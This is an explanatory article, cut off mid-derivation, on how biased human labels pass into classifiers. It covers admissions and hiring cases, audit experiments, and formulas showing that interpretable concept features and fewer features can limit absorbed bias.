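# Using interpretable concept features to limit the effect of biased labels on classifiers

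## Biased labels and features with a stated meaning

A classifier is a program that assigns people, texts or images to categories, such as "invite to interview" and "reject". Developers usually build one by giving a learning algorithm many past cases with their recorded outcomes, and the algorithm derives a rule that reproduces those outcomes as closely as possible. Some of these models instead predict a score, which an institution turns into a decision with a cutoff. In hiring, university admissions and content moderation, the recorded outcomes are mostly human judgments. If the people who made them favored one group, a model that reproduces the judgments well will also reproduce the favoritism. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proposes limiting this effect by giving the model only features that each have a stated meaning, such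 as an applicant's grade in calculus.

Suppose a school's evaluators have for years given women one point less, on a 20-point scale, than men with equally strong applications. The school trains a model on those scores to screen next year's applicants. Marking women down is the best way to predict the scores the evaluators would have given, so the model can learn to do it without being instructed to.

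Tokyo Medical University's entrance exam produced scores of this kind. The university confirmed in 2018 that it had altered results since 2006 or earlier to keep the number of women low. According to Arab News' *Japan medical school confirms altering scores to limit women* (2018), the school cut every applicant's first-stage score by 20 percent in that year's exam and then added at least 20 points for men.

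*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) describes an even earlier automated screener that copied such a bias. A staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London studied how his colleagues chose candidates for interview and wrote a program to do the same. He adjusted it until, by 1979, its results had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. It gave women and people from racial minorities a lower chance of an interview regardless of their academic record, and as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview for that reason alone. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program added no bias of its own. A person fitted it to the panel's choices, but a learning algorithm would have the same problem, because fitting those choices more closely also reproduces the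 panel's prejudice more closely.

### True labels, proxy labels and label bias

The school wants to predict an applicant's quality, the true label, but has no record of it. Instead, it has the evaluator's score, the proxy label. Label bias is a systematic difference between the two, which in this case favors a group.

In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) formally define label bias for yes-or-no labels as a difference between groups in the probability that the proxy label matches the true label. This definition is slightly too narrow because it ignores the direction of errors. If evaluators wrongly reject one woman in ten and wrongly admit one man in ten, the two probabilities are equal, although the labels plainly favor men. The broader term *group-dependent label noise* covers any errors whose rate, size or direction depends on a person's group.

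Li and colleagues also point out that nobody can detect label bias from the data alone, because whether a label is biased depends on what one wants to predict. A census record of who earns more than $50,000 may be accurate about income and still be a biased proxy for skill.

The most familiar source of label bias is the prejudice of evaluators, as at St George's. It also affects content moderation, where annotators are more likely to mark tweets in African American English as offensive.

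A badly chosen proxy can do the same damage even when no evaluator is prejudiced. The standard example is a program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The program predicted medical spending as a stand-in for illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those given extra help from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. This bias could arise even with accurate spending figures, because they measured spending rather than illness.

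Measurement error can also differ by group. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, measure what doctors want to know, but they err more often on darker skin. Li and colleagues cite a finding that the devices missed low blood oxygen roughly three times as often in Black patients. These sources of bias often occur together. Past promotions, for example, are a questionable proxy for skill, and managers' prejudices may also have influenced them.

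### Why more data does not help

Label errors are common, but most do little harm if they are random. Suppose evaluators' scores are right on average but vary around an applicant's true quality with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The average error is typically about 0.2 points across 100 similar applicants and about 0.02 across 10,000. A model that minimizes squared error in effect predicts the average score of similar applicants, so random errors affect its predictions less as the data grow.

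The deduction for women averages one point whether the dataset includes 100 women or 10,000, so more data only makes the estimate of it more precise. A learning algorithm fits the deduction like any other pattern, because doing so improves its predictions of the evaluators' scores and nothing in those scores marks the deduction as a mistake.

If one yes-or-no label in ten flips at random, applicants with a true 80 percent chance of a "yes" are labeled "yes" 74 percent of the time, and those with a true 30 percent chance 34 percent of the time. The rates move toward 50 percent and their order stays the same. But if evaluators turn a fifth of women's deserved "yes" labels into "no", women with a true 60 percent chance are labeled "yes" 48 percent of the time and fall behind men with a true 55 percent chance. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues,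 2026) reports, citing earlier work, that models that outline objects in images are likewise robust to random label errors but sensitive to biased labels even at a modest scale.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when someone overlooks label bias and collects more labels. Using census data on income, they constructed a "true" label by switching some women's labels from low to high income until both sexes had the same share of high earners. A method meant to improve fairness then chose up to 200 people to add to the training set with their original labels. The model was more accurate for women than for men when judged by the original labels, and the gap shrank as data were added. When judged by the constructed true labels, it was less accurate for women, and the gap grew. The same reversal appeared with 1,471 tweets, for which the researchers used the most biased annotator available for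 each tweet. The first experiment was a simulation and the second a worst case, so they show that the problem can occur but don't measure how often it does.

Checking fairness against the recorded labels is therefore a weak safeguard. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, construct a small example in which group A has correct labels and a quarter of group B's labels are wrong. Their classifier finds half of the qualified people in each group when measured against the recorded labels, but two thirds of them in group B and half in group A when measured against the true labels.

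### What the model receives

A model works on a representation of an application, which is a set of numbers that describes it. For text, developers often use a black-box embedding, in which a general-purpose neural network turns a résumé or essay into hundreds of numbers or more. Together these numbers capture a great deal about the document, but individually they have no stated meaning. With concept features, each number instead measures something people can name, such as years of work experience or the strength of a recommender's endorsement. Concept features are called rubric features when the concepts come from expert criteria and a grader, usually a language model, scores documents against them. A related design, the concept bottleneck model, first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from those alone.

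Deleting the gender field does little for the school if other information reveals gender. The application form at St George's had no question about race, so the program used surname and place of birth instead. In a widely reported case, an internal hiring algorithm at Amazon penalized résumés with terms like "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Most commentators blamed biased hiring records. Isley and colleagues note that unbiased records could have produced the same penalty if the model's features left out something relevant to the job that correlates with gender, and the model used the word as a substitute.

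The group predictability of a representation is how well a second model, trained on that representation, can predict group membership. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the second model ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, used this measure to study when biased labels do the most harm. They switched positive labels of the disadvantaged group to negative in the training data of seven datasets and left the test data unchanged. They then compared the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the model finds, for the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The table gives the gap with no labels switched and with all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels switched.

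| Dataset (grouping) | Group predictability (AUC) | Gap, original labels | Gap, all switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (gender) | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Census income (marital status) | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Violent crime rates (ethnicity) | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Census income (gender) | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions (skin type) | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Credit risk (age) | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
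| Reoffending (ethnicity) | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Employment (ethnicity) | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Switching every label is extreme, but switching just a fifth raised the gender gap in the income data from 0.08 to 0.21. In the reoffending and employment data, where group membership was hardest to predict, even switching every label made no statistically significant difference. These datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from within the income data, where the effect of the switched labels weakened as Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with gender, one at a time. However, they chose those features by correlation rather than by meaning.

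### Audit experiments

Group predictability describes a representation, so it does not show whether decisions treat two otherwise identical people differently. Social scientists test for this with audit or correspondence experiments, which change only the signals of group membership in an application.

In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés, to which they randomly assigned White-sounding or African-American-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with African-American-sounding names. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight additional years of experience. Ordinary hiring data cannot settle whether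 such a gap reflects discrimination, because employers observe things about applicants that researchers do not. Random assignment removes that doubt by making the names independent of everything else on the résumés. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they counted callbacks rather than job offers, and that some employers may not have noticed the race a name suggested.

Isley and colleagues apply the method to models. They prepare a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and similar cues, and run both through the model. Audit bias is the average difference between the two predictions. If the male versions score half a point higher on average, the audit bias is half a point in favor of men.

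Researchers have also audited general-purpose language models as recruiters, with reassuring but mixed results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models. The only one from 2023 favored White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, while every later one showed no significant gap or favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no demographic gap that survived statistical correction in 40,726 requests to five current models, though it calls names a thin signal. Neither study trained a model on biased labels, so they don't show that a model fitted to a school's own past scores would be fair. They matter here mainly because language models often score the concept features, and a scorer that reacted to names would bring gender back into those features.

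### The hypothesis and how it could fail

The deduction in the school's scores depends on gender alone, so a model can reproduce it only if its inputs help distinguish women's applications from men's. If the inputs are concept scores and half the applicants with each combination of scores are women, the one-point deduction lowers every prediction by half a point and leaves the ranking unchanged. Data from Ceccon and colleagues are consistent with this. In the three datasets where group membership was hardest to predict, switching the disadvantaged group's labels also lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate. The hypothesis is that a model trained on concept features will learn less of the bias in its labels than one trained on a black-box embedding, provided the concepts cover what matters for the decision and carry little information about the group.

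That proviso may not hold. Men and women may differ in what they studied or where they worked, so even accurate concept scores could reveal gender. The scores may also contain information beyond the concepts they are named for, which is called leakage. For example, a language model that grades the strength of an endorsement might respond to the pronouns in the letter. Many faint traces of gender could together be enough for the classifier to reproduce the deduction.

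Biased labels may also distort the weights on legitimate concepts. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service. If women do more of it and evaluators marked women down, public service will look less valuable in the data than it is, and the model will give it too little weight. Changing the names and pronouns in an application does not change its record of public service, so audit bias could be zero even if qualified women still lost places.

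## How a model absorbs biased labels

The school's one-point deduction for women can affect next year's applicants only through what the model's inputs reveal about gender. Isley and colleagues turn this idea into a formula, Proposition 2, for how much label bias a model will absorb.

### Label errors that depend only on group

An applicant's recorded score is Y + B, where Y is the true score and B is the evaluators' error. The formula mainly assumes that, among applicants of the same gender, the error is unrelated to the rest of the application. This assumption can hold even if evaluators erratically take two points from one woman and none from the next, but it fails if they systematically take more from engineers than from historians of the same gender.

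Now consider a model with so much data that it predicts exactly the average recorded score of all applicants who share a representation r. That average has two parts. One is the average true score at r, which is what the model would predict if it had learned from true scores. The other is the average error at r. If π(r) is the share of men among applicants with representation r, the average error is π(r) times the men's mean error plus 1 − π(r) times the women's mean error. By the assumption, these two means are the same at every r, so rearranging the terms gives:

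biased prediction = unbiased prediction + women's mean error + (men's mean error − women's mean error) × π(r)

The women's mean error shifts every prediction by the same amount, so only the last term can change the ranking. We call the difference in brackets the label gap.

At the school, the women's mean error is −1 and the men's is 0, so the label gap is 1. If only women have a certain representation r, π(r) is 0 and the model's prediction for them is one point too low. If only men have it, the prediction is correct. If equal numbers of men and women have it, the prediction is half a point too low for both.

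The formula holds for any relationship between features and scores, but it assumes the representation is fixed. That is reasonable when a developer fits a simple model on top of a finished embedding, as Isley and colleagues did. A neural network that learns its own representation from biased labels may separate the groups more sharply, which strengthens the signal that carries the bias. In their study of image segmentation, Parikh and colleagues raised the label bias in a set of face images from zero to its maximum. The silhouette score, which measures how tightly the images cluster by gender inside the network and cannot exceed 1, rose from 0.137 to 0.536.

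### From predictions to audit bias

The women's mean error is the same for the male- and female-presenting versions of an application, so it cancels out of the audit bias. This leaves:

audit bias = baseline audit bias + label gap × group signal

The baseline is the audit bias of a model that learned from true scores. The group signal is the average difference in π between the two versions of an application. It measures how much more likely the application is to come from a man, judging by its representation, when its gender cues are male.

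Isley and colleagues treated real admissions scores as the true labels. They then added a random amount averaging b points to each man's score and subtracted such an amount from each woman's, so the label gap was 2b. For their black-box embeddings they estimated a group signal of 0.91, by swapping the gender cues in real applications, and a baseline of −0.64, which means that the model trained on the original scores favored female-presenting applications. With b = 1, the formula gives

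−0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18 points.

The same application would therefore score 1.18 points higher if it appeared to come from a man. The scale runs from 4 to 20, and most applicants score between 10 and 17. Each further point of b adds 1.82 points of audit bias, so b = 2.5, the largest value in the experiment, gives an audit bias of 3.91 points.

The baseline estimate is imprecise, at ±0.56, so the result of 1.18 is imprecise too. The group signal is much more certain, at ±0.01. An audit can also miss label bias altogether. When b is about 0.35, the two terms in the formula cancel and the audit bias is zero, even though the recorded scores favor men by 0.7 points.

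The altered applications must resemble ones that real people submit. Otherwise π has no meaning for them, because π is a share among actual applicants.

### The exact version for ridge regression

Proposition 2 describes a model with unlimited data. Isley and colleagues had 1,112 applications and about 1,000 numbers for each, so no model could have learned the averages exactly. Their Proposition A1 shows that the formula can still hold exactly in a finite sample for ridge regression, their main method.

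Ridge regression gives each feature a weight and predicts the weighted sum. It chooses the weights that minimize the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, which keeps the model from fitting accidents of the data. If R is the table of features with one row per applicant, y the column of labels and λ the strength of the penalty, the weights are

(RᵀR + λI)⁻¹Rᵀy.

The labels y appear only once in the formula for the weights, as the last factor. Fitting the model to the sum of two label columns therefore gives the same weights as fitting it to each column separately and adding the two sets of weights.

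The recorded scores are a sum of four columns:

- the true scores;
- the women's mean error, which is the same number for everyone;
- the label gap times a column with 1 for each man and 0 for each woman;
- whatever remains of each evaluator's error.

In Isley and colleagues' table, each feature has an average of zero, so the constant column contributes nothing to the weights. The remainder also contributes nothing if it is uncorrelated with every feature. In that case, the weights of the model trained on biased scores equal the weights of the model trained on true scores plus the label gap times the weights of a ridge model that predicts gender from the same features.

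In real data the remainder will have small chance correlations with some features, so the match is close but not exact. The result also requires the same λ in every fit, but in the experiment λ was tuned separately for each model. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, use the labels to decide how to divide up the applicants, so their predictions are not a simple sum of this kind. Isley and colleagues found that the formula matched them less closely.

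### The gap between real men and women

Admissions depend on how the model scores real men and women, who may differ in their studies and careers as well as their names. Isley and colleagues give no formula for the gap between men's and women's scores, but one follows from Proposition 2 with some algebra.

Average the biased predictions over the real men, do the same for the real women, and subtract. The biased labels add the label gap times the difference between men's average π and women's average π. Let p be the share of men among all applicants and write E for an average over all of them. Men occur at each r in proportion to π(r), so their average π is E[π²]/p. Women occur in proportion to 1 − π(r), so theirs is (p − E[π²])/(1 − p). The difference is

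(E[π²] − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The numerator is the variance of π, and the denominator is the variance of group membership when men count as 1 and women as 0. Their ratio is R², the share of the variance in group membership that the representation explains. Hence:

added gap between real men and women = label gap × R²

Medical statisticians use the same identity for a different purpose. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* notes that the variance of predicted disease risks, divided by its maximum, equals the difference in average predicted risk between people with and without the disease. According to *Visualizing a marker’s degrees of necessity and of sufficiency*, this ratio measures explained variation only for a calibrated model, one whose predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Here, π is calibrated by definition, but a gender predictor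 estimated from limited data may not be.

R² is usually much lower than you would expect from the AUC. The table shows how the two correspond in a simple case: the groups are the same size, and all the information about gender is in a single score that follows a bell curve of the same width in each group. The last column shows the gap added by a 2-point label gap, as with b = 1.

| Group predictability (AUC) | R² | Added gap in points |
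|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

If a representation reveals only a little about gender, a model trained on it learns only a small part of the bias. But an audit can fail to detect that part. Suppose half the school's applicants studied economics and half studied social work, and that 80 percent of the economists are men and 80 percent of the social workers are women. If the model's only input is the field of study, changing the name on an application has no effect, so the audit bias is zero.

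The evaluators' one-point deduction for women still lowers the average recorded score by 0.2 points among economists and 0.8 among social workers, and the model reproduces both reductions. In the model's scores, men lose an average of 0.32 points and women 0.68. The gap of 0.36 equals the R² in this example. Male social workers lose 0.8 points each, although the evaluators never marked them down.

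In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue that being able to recover the group from a representation does not by itself explain unfair predictions, because relevant features such as disease symptoms can also differ between groups. The formula supports this for accurate labels, because the label gap is then zero and R² has no effect. When labels are biased, however, R² determines how much of the bias enters the predictions.

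### Yes-or-no labels

Many institutions record only a decision, such as "admit" or "reject". The labeling error then depends on the true label, because evaluators can turn a deserved "yes" into a "no" but cannot lower a deserved "no". Wang and colleagues therefore define two error rates for each group, one for examples whose true label is positive and one for those whose true label is negative, and use these rates to correct the training objective.

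If evaluators flip 30 percent of women's deserved "yes" labels to "no", a woman's true 90 percent chance of a "yes" falls to 63 percent, a loss of 27 percentage points. A true 10 percent chance falls to 7 percent, a loss of 3 points. The average error varies with the strength of the application, so the assumption behind Proposition 2 fails.

A more general rule still applies. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write a model's ideal prediction as a weighted average of the rates in each group:

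chance of a "yes" label at r = π(r) × men's rate at r + (1 − π(r)) × women's rate at r

This is the law of total probability and requires no assumption about the errors. If the representation identifies the group, the model can apply each group's own rate. If it contains no information about the group, π(r) equals the overall share of men, and the model applies the same weighted average of the groups' rates to everyone.

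Suppose every applicant has a 60 percent chance of deserving a "yes" and evaluators flip 30 percent of women's "yes" labels to "no". The recorded "yes" rate for women is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

| What the model can tell about gender | Prediction for men | Prediction for women |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Nothing, with equal numbers of men and women | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Only that the applicant's concept profile is 80 percent female | 0.456 | 0.456 |

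In the last row, the prediction is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.42. The model gives men and women with that profile the same prediction, and an audit that leaves the concept scores unchanged finds no bias. But people with the profile, most of whom are women, get lower predictions than equally qualified people with other profiles.

A cutoff can turn these modest differences into total exclusion. Suppose the school admits everyone whose predicted chance exceeds 0.5. If it uses the model that has access to gender, it admits all the men and none of the women. It admits everyone if it uses the model that has no information about gender. The applicants in the third row are all rejected, including the men.

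*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes the same effect in a theoretical model where the classifier can see group membership. The best possible rule is wrong about each person with probability η, and evaluators flip a share ν of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. Among members of that group whom the best rule would accept, a fraction (1 − η)(1 − ν) still have positive labels. Once that fraction drops below one half, the classifier with the fewest errors on the recorded data rejects them all. If η is one third, this happens when evaluators flip more than a quarter of the group's positive labels.

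Experiments on medical images are broadly consistent with the weighted average. Jones and Glocker compared eleven combinations of dataset and group. The AUC for telling the groups apart ranged from 0.642 (sex, from photographs of the retina) to 0.986 (sex, from chest X-rays). In each training set they switched 25 percent of one group's positive labels to negative, then tested the disease classifiers on the original labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination with an AUC below 0.9. Above that, the group with the switched labels lost more accuracy as the AUC rose. Jones and Glocker note that the switched labels were a small share of the total, so the other group's correct labels mostly made up for them where the groups were hard to tell apart. With larger label errors, accuracy might have fallen significantly even at an AUC below 0.9.

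Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, made a more direct comparison using about 192,000 mammograms. Their network classified breast tissue as dense or not dense. In one subgroup only, they relabeled 30 percent of patients in the second-densest of four categories as "not dense". Depending on the run, the subgroup was either all images from one manufacturer's scanners, which a network could identify perfectly, or a random third of the images, which no network could identify.

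When the biased labels affected images from Fujifilm scanners, which supplied 2.7 percent of the total, the share of dense cases that the network found on those scanners fell from 0.923 to 0.750. The share changed by less than one percentage point on the other two makes of scanner. When the biased labels affected a random third of the images, the share stayed at about 0.91 in all three thirds.

That last result depended on choosing the cutoff with correct labels. Stanley and colleagues set the cutoff so that 10 percent of the negative cases in a separate validation set would test positive. If the validation labels had the same bias, some dense cases were labeled negative and counted as false alarms, so the cutoff had to rise to keep the false alarm rate at 10 percent. The share of dense cases found then fell to about 0.83 in all three random thirds. For Hologic scanners, which supplied 89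 percent of the images, it fell to 0.518 when their labels were biased, compared with 0.898 when the cutoff was based on correct labels. A school that sets an admissions cutoff from biased past decisions could have a similar problem, even if its model cannot tell men from women. However, the mammogram errors were simulated, and the subgroups were scanners rather than groups of people.

The weighted average also explains an odd finding by Ceccon and colleagues. After they switched a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, in six of eight comparisons removing that group from the training data left a smaller gap in true positive rates than keeping it. Most of the differences were small relative to their variation, however. A model trained only on the advantaged group learns that group's uncorrupted rate. As Blum and Stangl note, training this way would solve the problem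 if the best rule for one group were also the best for the other. Otherwise, the model may misclassify people in the excluded group.

### Missing features and Amazon's hiring tool

The baseline of −0.64 needs its own explanation, because Isley and colleagues had not yet added any bias to those labels. Their Proposition 3 offers one, for linear models. Let s be the average change in each feature when an application switches from female-presenting to male-presenting, and let α be the weight of each feature in an ordinary least-squares prediction of the true score. The audit bias is

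s · α,

the sum over all features of the change times the weight. The weights are the inverse of the features' covariance matrix times their covariances with the score. A feature thus contributes to audit bias if it changes with gender cues and has a weight in the prediction, whether or not the labels are biased.

Even when labels are accurate, a model can learn to put weight on gender cues if its representation omits something relevant. Suppose that extensive public service is worth two points of true quality, that 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men have it, and that the groups are otherwise equal. A model trained on a representation that captures names but not public service will give a female name a weight of 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 points, because the name helps predict public service. The audit bias is −0.4, in favor of women. If the developer adds public service to the features,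 the weight on the name drops to zero.

Economists call this omitted-variable bias. Isley and colleagues suspect it in their own baseline, because models with a broader set of features had almost no audit bias on the original scores. If the admissions officers had given women higher scores because of their gender, those models should have reproduced the preference, since the broader set of features still revealed gender.

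*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes a related test for whether a feature stands in for missing information. The test adds that information to the model and checks whether the model stops using the feature. In an example the paper quotes, membership in a Facebook group might stop predicting insurance claims once the model includes applicants' genetic risk of cancer. The test can fail if the suspected stand-in predicts the label better than the real information does. Biased labels create this risk because gender may predict a prejudiced evaluator's score better than some qualifications do.

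Isley and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Amazon's abandoned hiring tool. Dastin (2018) based *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* on accounts from five people familiar with the project. A team that began work in 2014 built 500 models for different jobs and locations, using résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models tracked about 50,000 terms. They penalized the word "women's" and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges.

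Missing features, as well as biased hiring records, could explain some details in Dastin's report. The models gave little weight to skills that were common among applicants for technical jobs, such as writing particular programming languages. They favored verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, including "executed" and "captured". If the terms the models used did not reflect the experience that distinguished strong candidates, and men in the applicant pool had more of that experience, the models could have relied on words associated with men instead, even if the hiring records were fair.

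The report cannot settle the question, because it does not specify what outcome the models predicted and attributes the bias to most past applicants being men. A male majority alone would not produce a penalty in a model with accurate outcome labels and complete features. It could if the models simply gave higher scores to résumés that resembled earlier ones. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, which suggests its problems went beyond gender. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

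Removing the penalty would require better labels if it came from prejudiced hiring, or better features if it came from missing information. Amazon at first did neither and instead edited the models to ignore the particular terms. People familiar with the project said the models might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways.

### When the bias depends on the features

In the admissions experiment, the label error depended only on gender because Isley and colleagues had added it that way. Real evaluators may also respond to particular subjects, jobs or activities. The men's and women's mean errors then vary with r, and the average error becomes

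π(r) × men's mean error at r + (1 − π(r)) × women's mean error at r.

If evaluators give every economics graduate an undeserved extra point, regardless of gender, the two mean errors are equal and π cancels out. A model that has the field of study as an input can absorb the whole point, even if its inputs contain little information about gender. This favors men if they are more likely than women to have studied economics. Concept features offer no protection here, because the field of study is one of the concepts.

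Evaluators may also be prejudiced only about certain qualifications. Suppose they add two points for a man's top grade in calculus but only one for a woman's, although both deserve two. If equal numbers of men and women have the grade, a model that cannot tell men from women will add 1.5 points for each of them. That is half a point more than the evaluators gave the women and half a point less than they gave the men. Both groups now lose half a point relative to applicants whose strengths the evaluators credited in full.

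The recorded scores do not show which kind of bias produced them. Jones and Glocker argue that any training dataset has opposing causal explanations that fit it equally well but call for different models. If women at the school receive lower scores, the evaluators may have marked down women or the fields women more often choose. Concept features could block much of the first bias but would pass on the second.

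## When using fewer features gives better predictions

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when labels are biased, a "kitchen-sink" model, which receives every available feature, can predict the recorded label (the proxy) better and the true label worse than a model with fewer features. Developers often include every feature they have because, with enough data, a useful feature improves the predictions and a useless one gets almost no weight. This reasoning is correct for the recorded label but can be wrong for the true one.

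Suppose a group of applicants to the school have identical concept scores, half of them are women, and the men and women are equally good on average. Because the evaluators deduct one point from women's scores, a model that uses only the concept scores predicts half a point too low for everyone, which adds 0.25 to its mean squared error on true quality. A model that also uses gender makes predictions that are correct on average for the men and one point too low for the women, which adds 0.5. Measured against the evaluators' scores, however, the model that uses gender has the lower error, also by 0.25.

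### The theorem

Let Y be the true label, Y′ the proxy label, X the features that both models receive and Z the extra features. The smaller model's prediction S is the average proxy label among people with the same X. The kitchen-sink model's prediction K is the average among people with the same X and Z. Theorem 1 of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compares their mean squared errors:

K's extra error on the true label = K's improvement on the proxy label − 2 × E[Cov(K, Y | X)]

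The covariance is taken among people who have the same values for every feature in the smaller model. It is positive if those with higher predictions from the kitchen-sink model have higher true labels. The proof has three steps.

1. Expand both squared errors. The Y² terms cancel, so K's extra error is E[K²] − E[S²] − 2(E[KY] − E[SY]).
2. Among people with the same X, the average of K is S. Hence E[K²] − E[S²] is the average variance of K among such people. By the law of total variance, this is also the amount by which Z reduces the error on the proxy label.
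3. For the same reason, E[KY] − E[SY] is the average covariance of K and Y among people with the same X.

The kitchen-sink model predicts the true label better than the smaller model only if the average covariance is more than half the improvement on the proxy. That improvement is never negative, and it is positive whenever the two models' predictions differ. So if their predictions differ and the average covariance is zero or negative, the smaller model predicts the true label better.

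The theorem doesn't assume a particular kind of label bias, but it does assume that both models have learned the exact averages. With limited data, extra features can also make predictions worse even when the labels are accurate, because the model can fit chance patterns in the sample.

### A rule for a single feature

Corollary 1 covers the case where Z is one feature and enters the kitchen-sink prediction with a fixed weight c, so that K = f(X) + cZ. Among people with the same X, only cZ varies, so the covariance of K and the true label Y is c times the covariance of Z and Y. The covariance of Z and the proxy is c times the variance of Z, so it has the same sign as c. If Z is related to the proxy and the true label in opposite directions, the covariance of K and Y is therefore negative, and dropping Z improves predictions of the true label. Dropping Z also helps if it is related to the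 proxy but, on average, unrelated to the true label.

Z can make predictions worse even when biased and true labels would give it weights of the same sign. Suppose training on the biased labels gives Z a weight of c, and training on true labels would give it a weight of t. By the theorem, Z makes predictions worse when c² > 2ct. A feature is therefore worth dropping if the biased labels give it more than twice the weight that true labels would, or a weight of the opposite sign.

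This differs from dropping every feature that correlates with the group, as Ceccon and colleagues did in their income data. Suppose extensive public service is again worth two points of true quality, and that women make up 60 percent of the applicants who have it and 40 percent of the others. The one-point deduction for women lowers the apparent value of public service by 0.2 points, to 1.8. The model then gives public service slightly too little weight, but it would be less accurate without that feature. A woman's first name should get no weight once the relevant qualifications are in the model, so any weight it gets from the deduction is harmful.

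### When more features do help

The theorem can also be written as a statement about one model at a time. Because a model trained on proxy labels predicts the average true label plus the average label error, its mean squared error on the true label is the sum of two quantities:

- the unexplained variance, which is how much true labels still vary among people with the same features;
- the absorbed error, which is the average square of the label error that the features predict.

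Adding features never increases the unexplained variance or reduces the absorbed error. It improves predictions only when the unexplained variance falls by more than the absorbed error rises.

The case for using fewer features depends on the extra features helping to predict the label error. If the error is independent of all the features, its average is the same for every combination of feature values, so adding features can't make the model learn more of it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that the model with all the features is then at least as accurate on the true label as the smaller one. An evaluator who is merely erratic, or equally harsh to everyone, is therefore no reason to withhold features.

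### Why past arrests reverse the sign

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use a model of criminal risk to show how a feature can be positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true label. Judges in the United States often use risk scores when deciding whether to detain someone before trial. They want to know whether the person will commit a crime, but the scores come from data on arrests and convictions. Arrests depend on where people live as well as on what they do. The paper cites a similar finding for speeding tickets, which differed between neighborhoods even after researchers used mobile phone movement to account for actual speeding.

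Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but police make an arrest for half of all offenses in the first person's neighborhood and for a fifth in the second's. The first person has then probably committed about six offenses, and the second about fifteen. If their behavior persists, the first person is less likely to offend again, but may still be more likely to be arrested again because police there catch more offenders.

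Past arrests are a collider, a variable with two separate causes, which here are policing and criminal behavior. The two may be unrelated in the whole population, but among people with the same number of arrests, more policing implies less crime, because either could account for the arrests.

In the mathematical version, every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Policing affects arrests with strength α, the neighborhood affects behavior with strength β, behavior affects arrests with strength γ, and past and future behavior are related with strength δ. If β is zero, the covariance between policing and future behavior, given past arrests, is −αγδ. The reversal therefore occurs only if α, γ and δ are all nonzero. The corresponding covariance with future arrests is never negative.

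Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set α, γ and δ to 0.4. With β at zero, their formulas give these mean squared errors:

| Model | Error on future arrests (proxy) | Error on future behavior (true label) |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighborhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

The model that includes the neighborhood predicts behavior worse than predicting the average for everyone, which would give an error of 1. The two covariances have opposite signs only until β reaches about 0.09, but the smaller model remains more accurate until β reaches about 0.38. Between those values, the neighborhood is correlated with future crime, but training on the arrest data gives it more than twice the weight that would best predict future crime.

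### Felony arrests with simulated offending

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues repeated the comparison with 25,918 real felony arrests from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict rearrest. The smaller one used age and the number of past arrests, as many risk tools do, and the larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district.

Nobody has a record of who actually committed further crimes, so the researchers simulated it. Each person offended with a probability whose log-odds were

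−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ × (1 if the district was heavily policed, otherwise 0).

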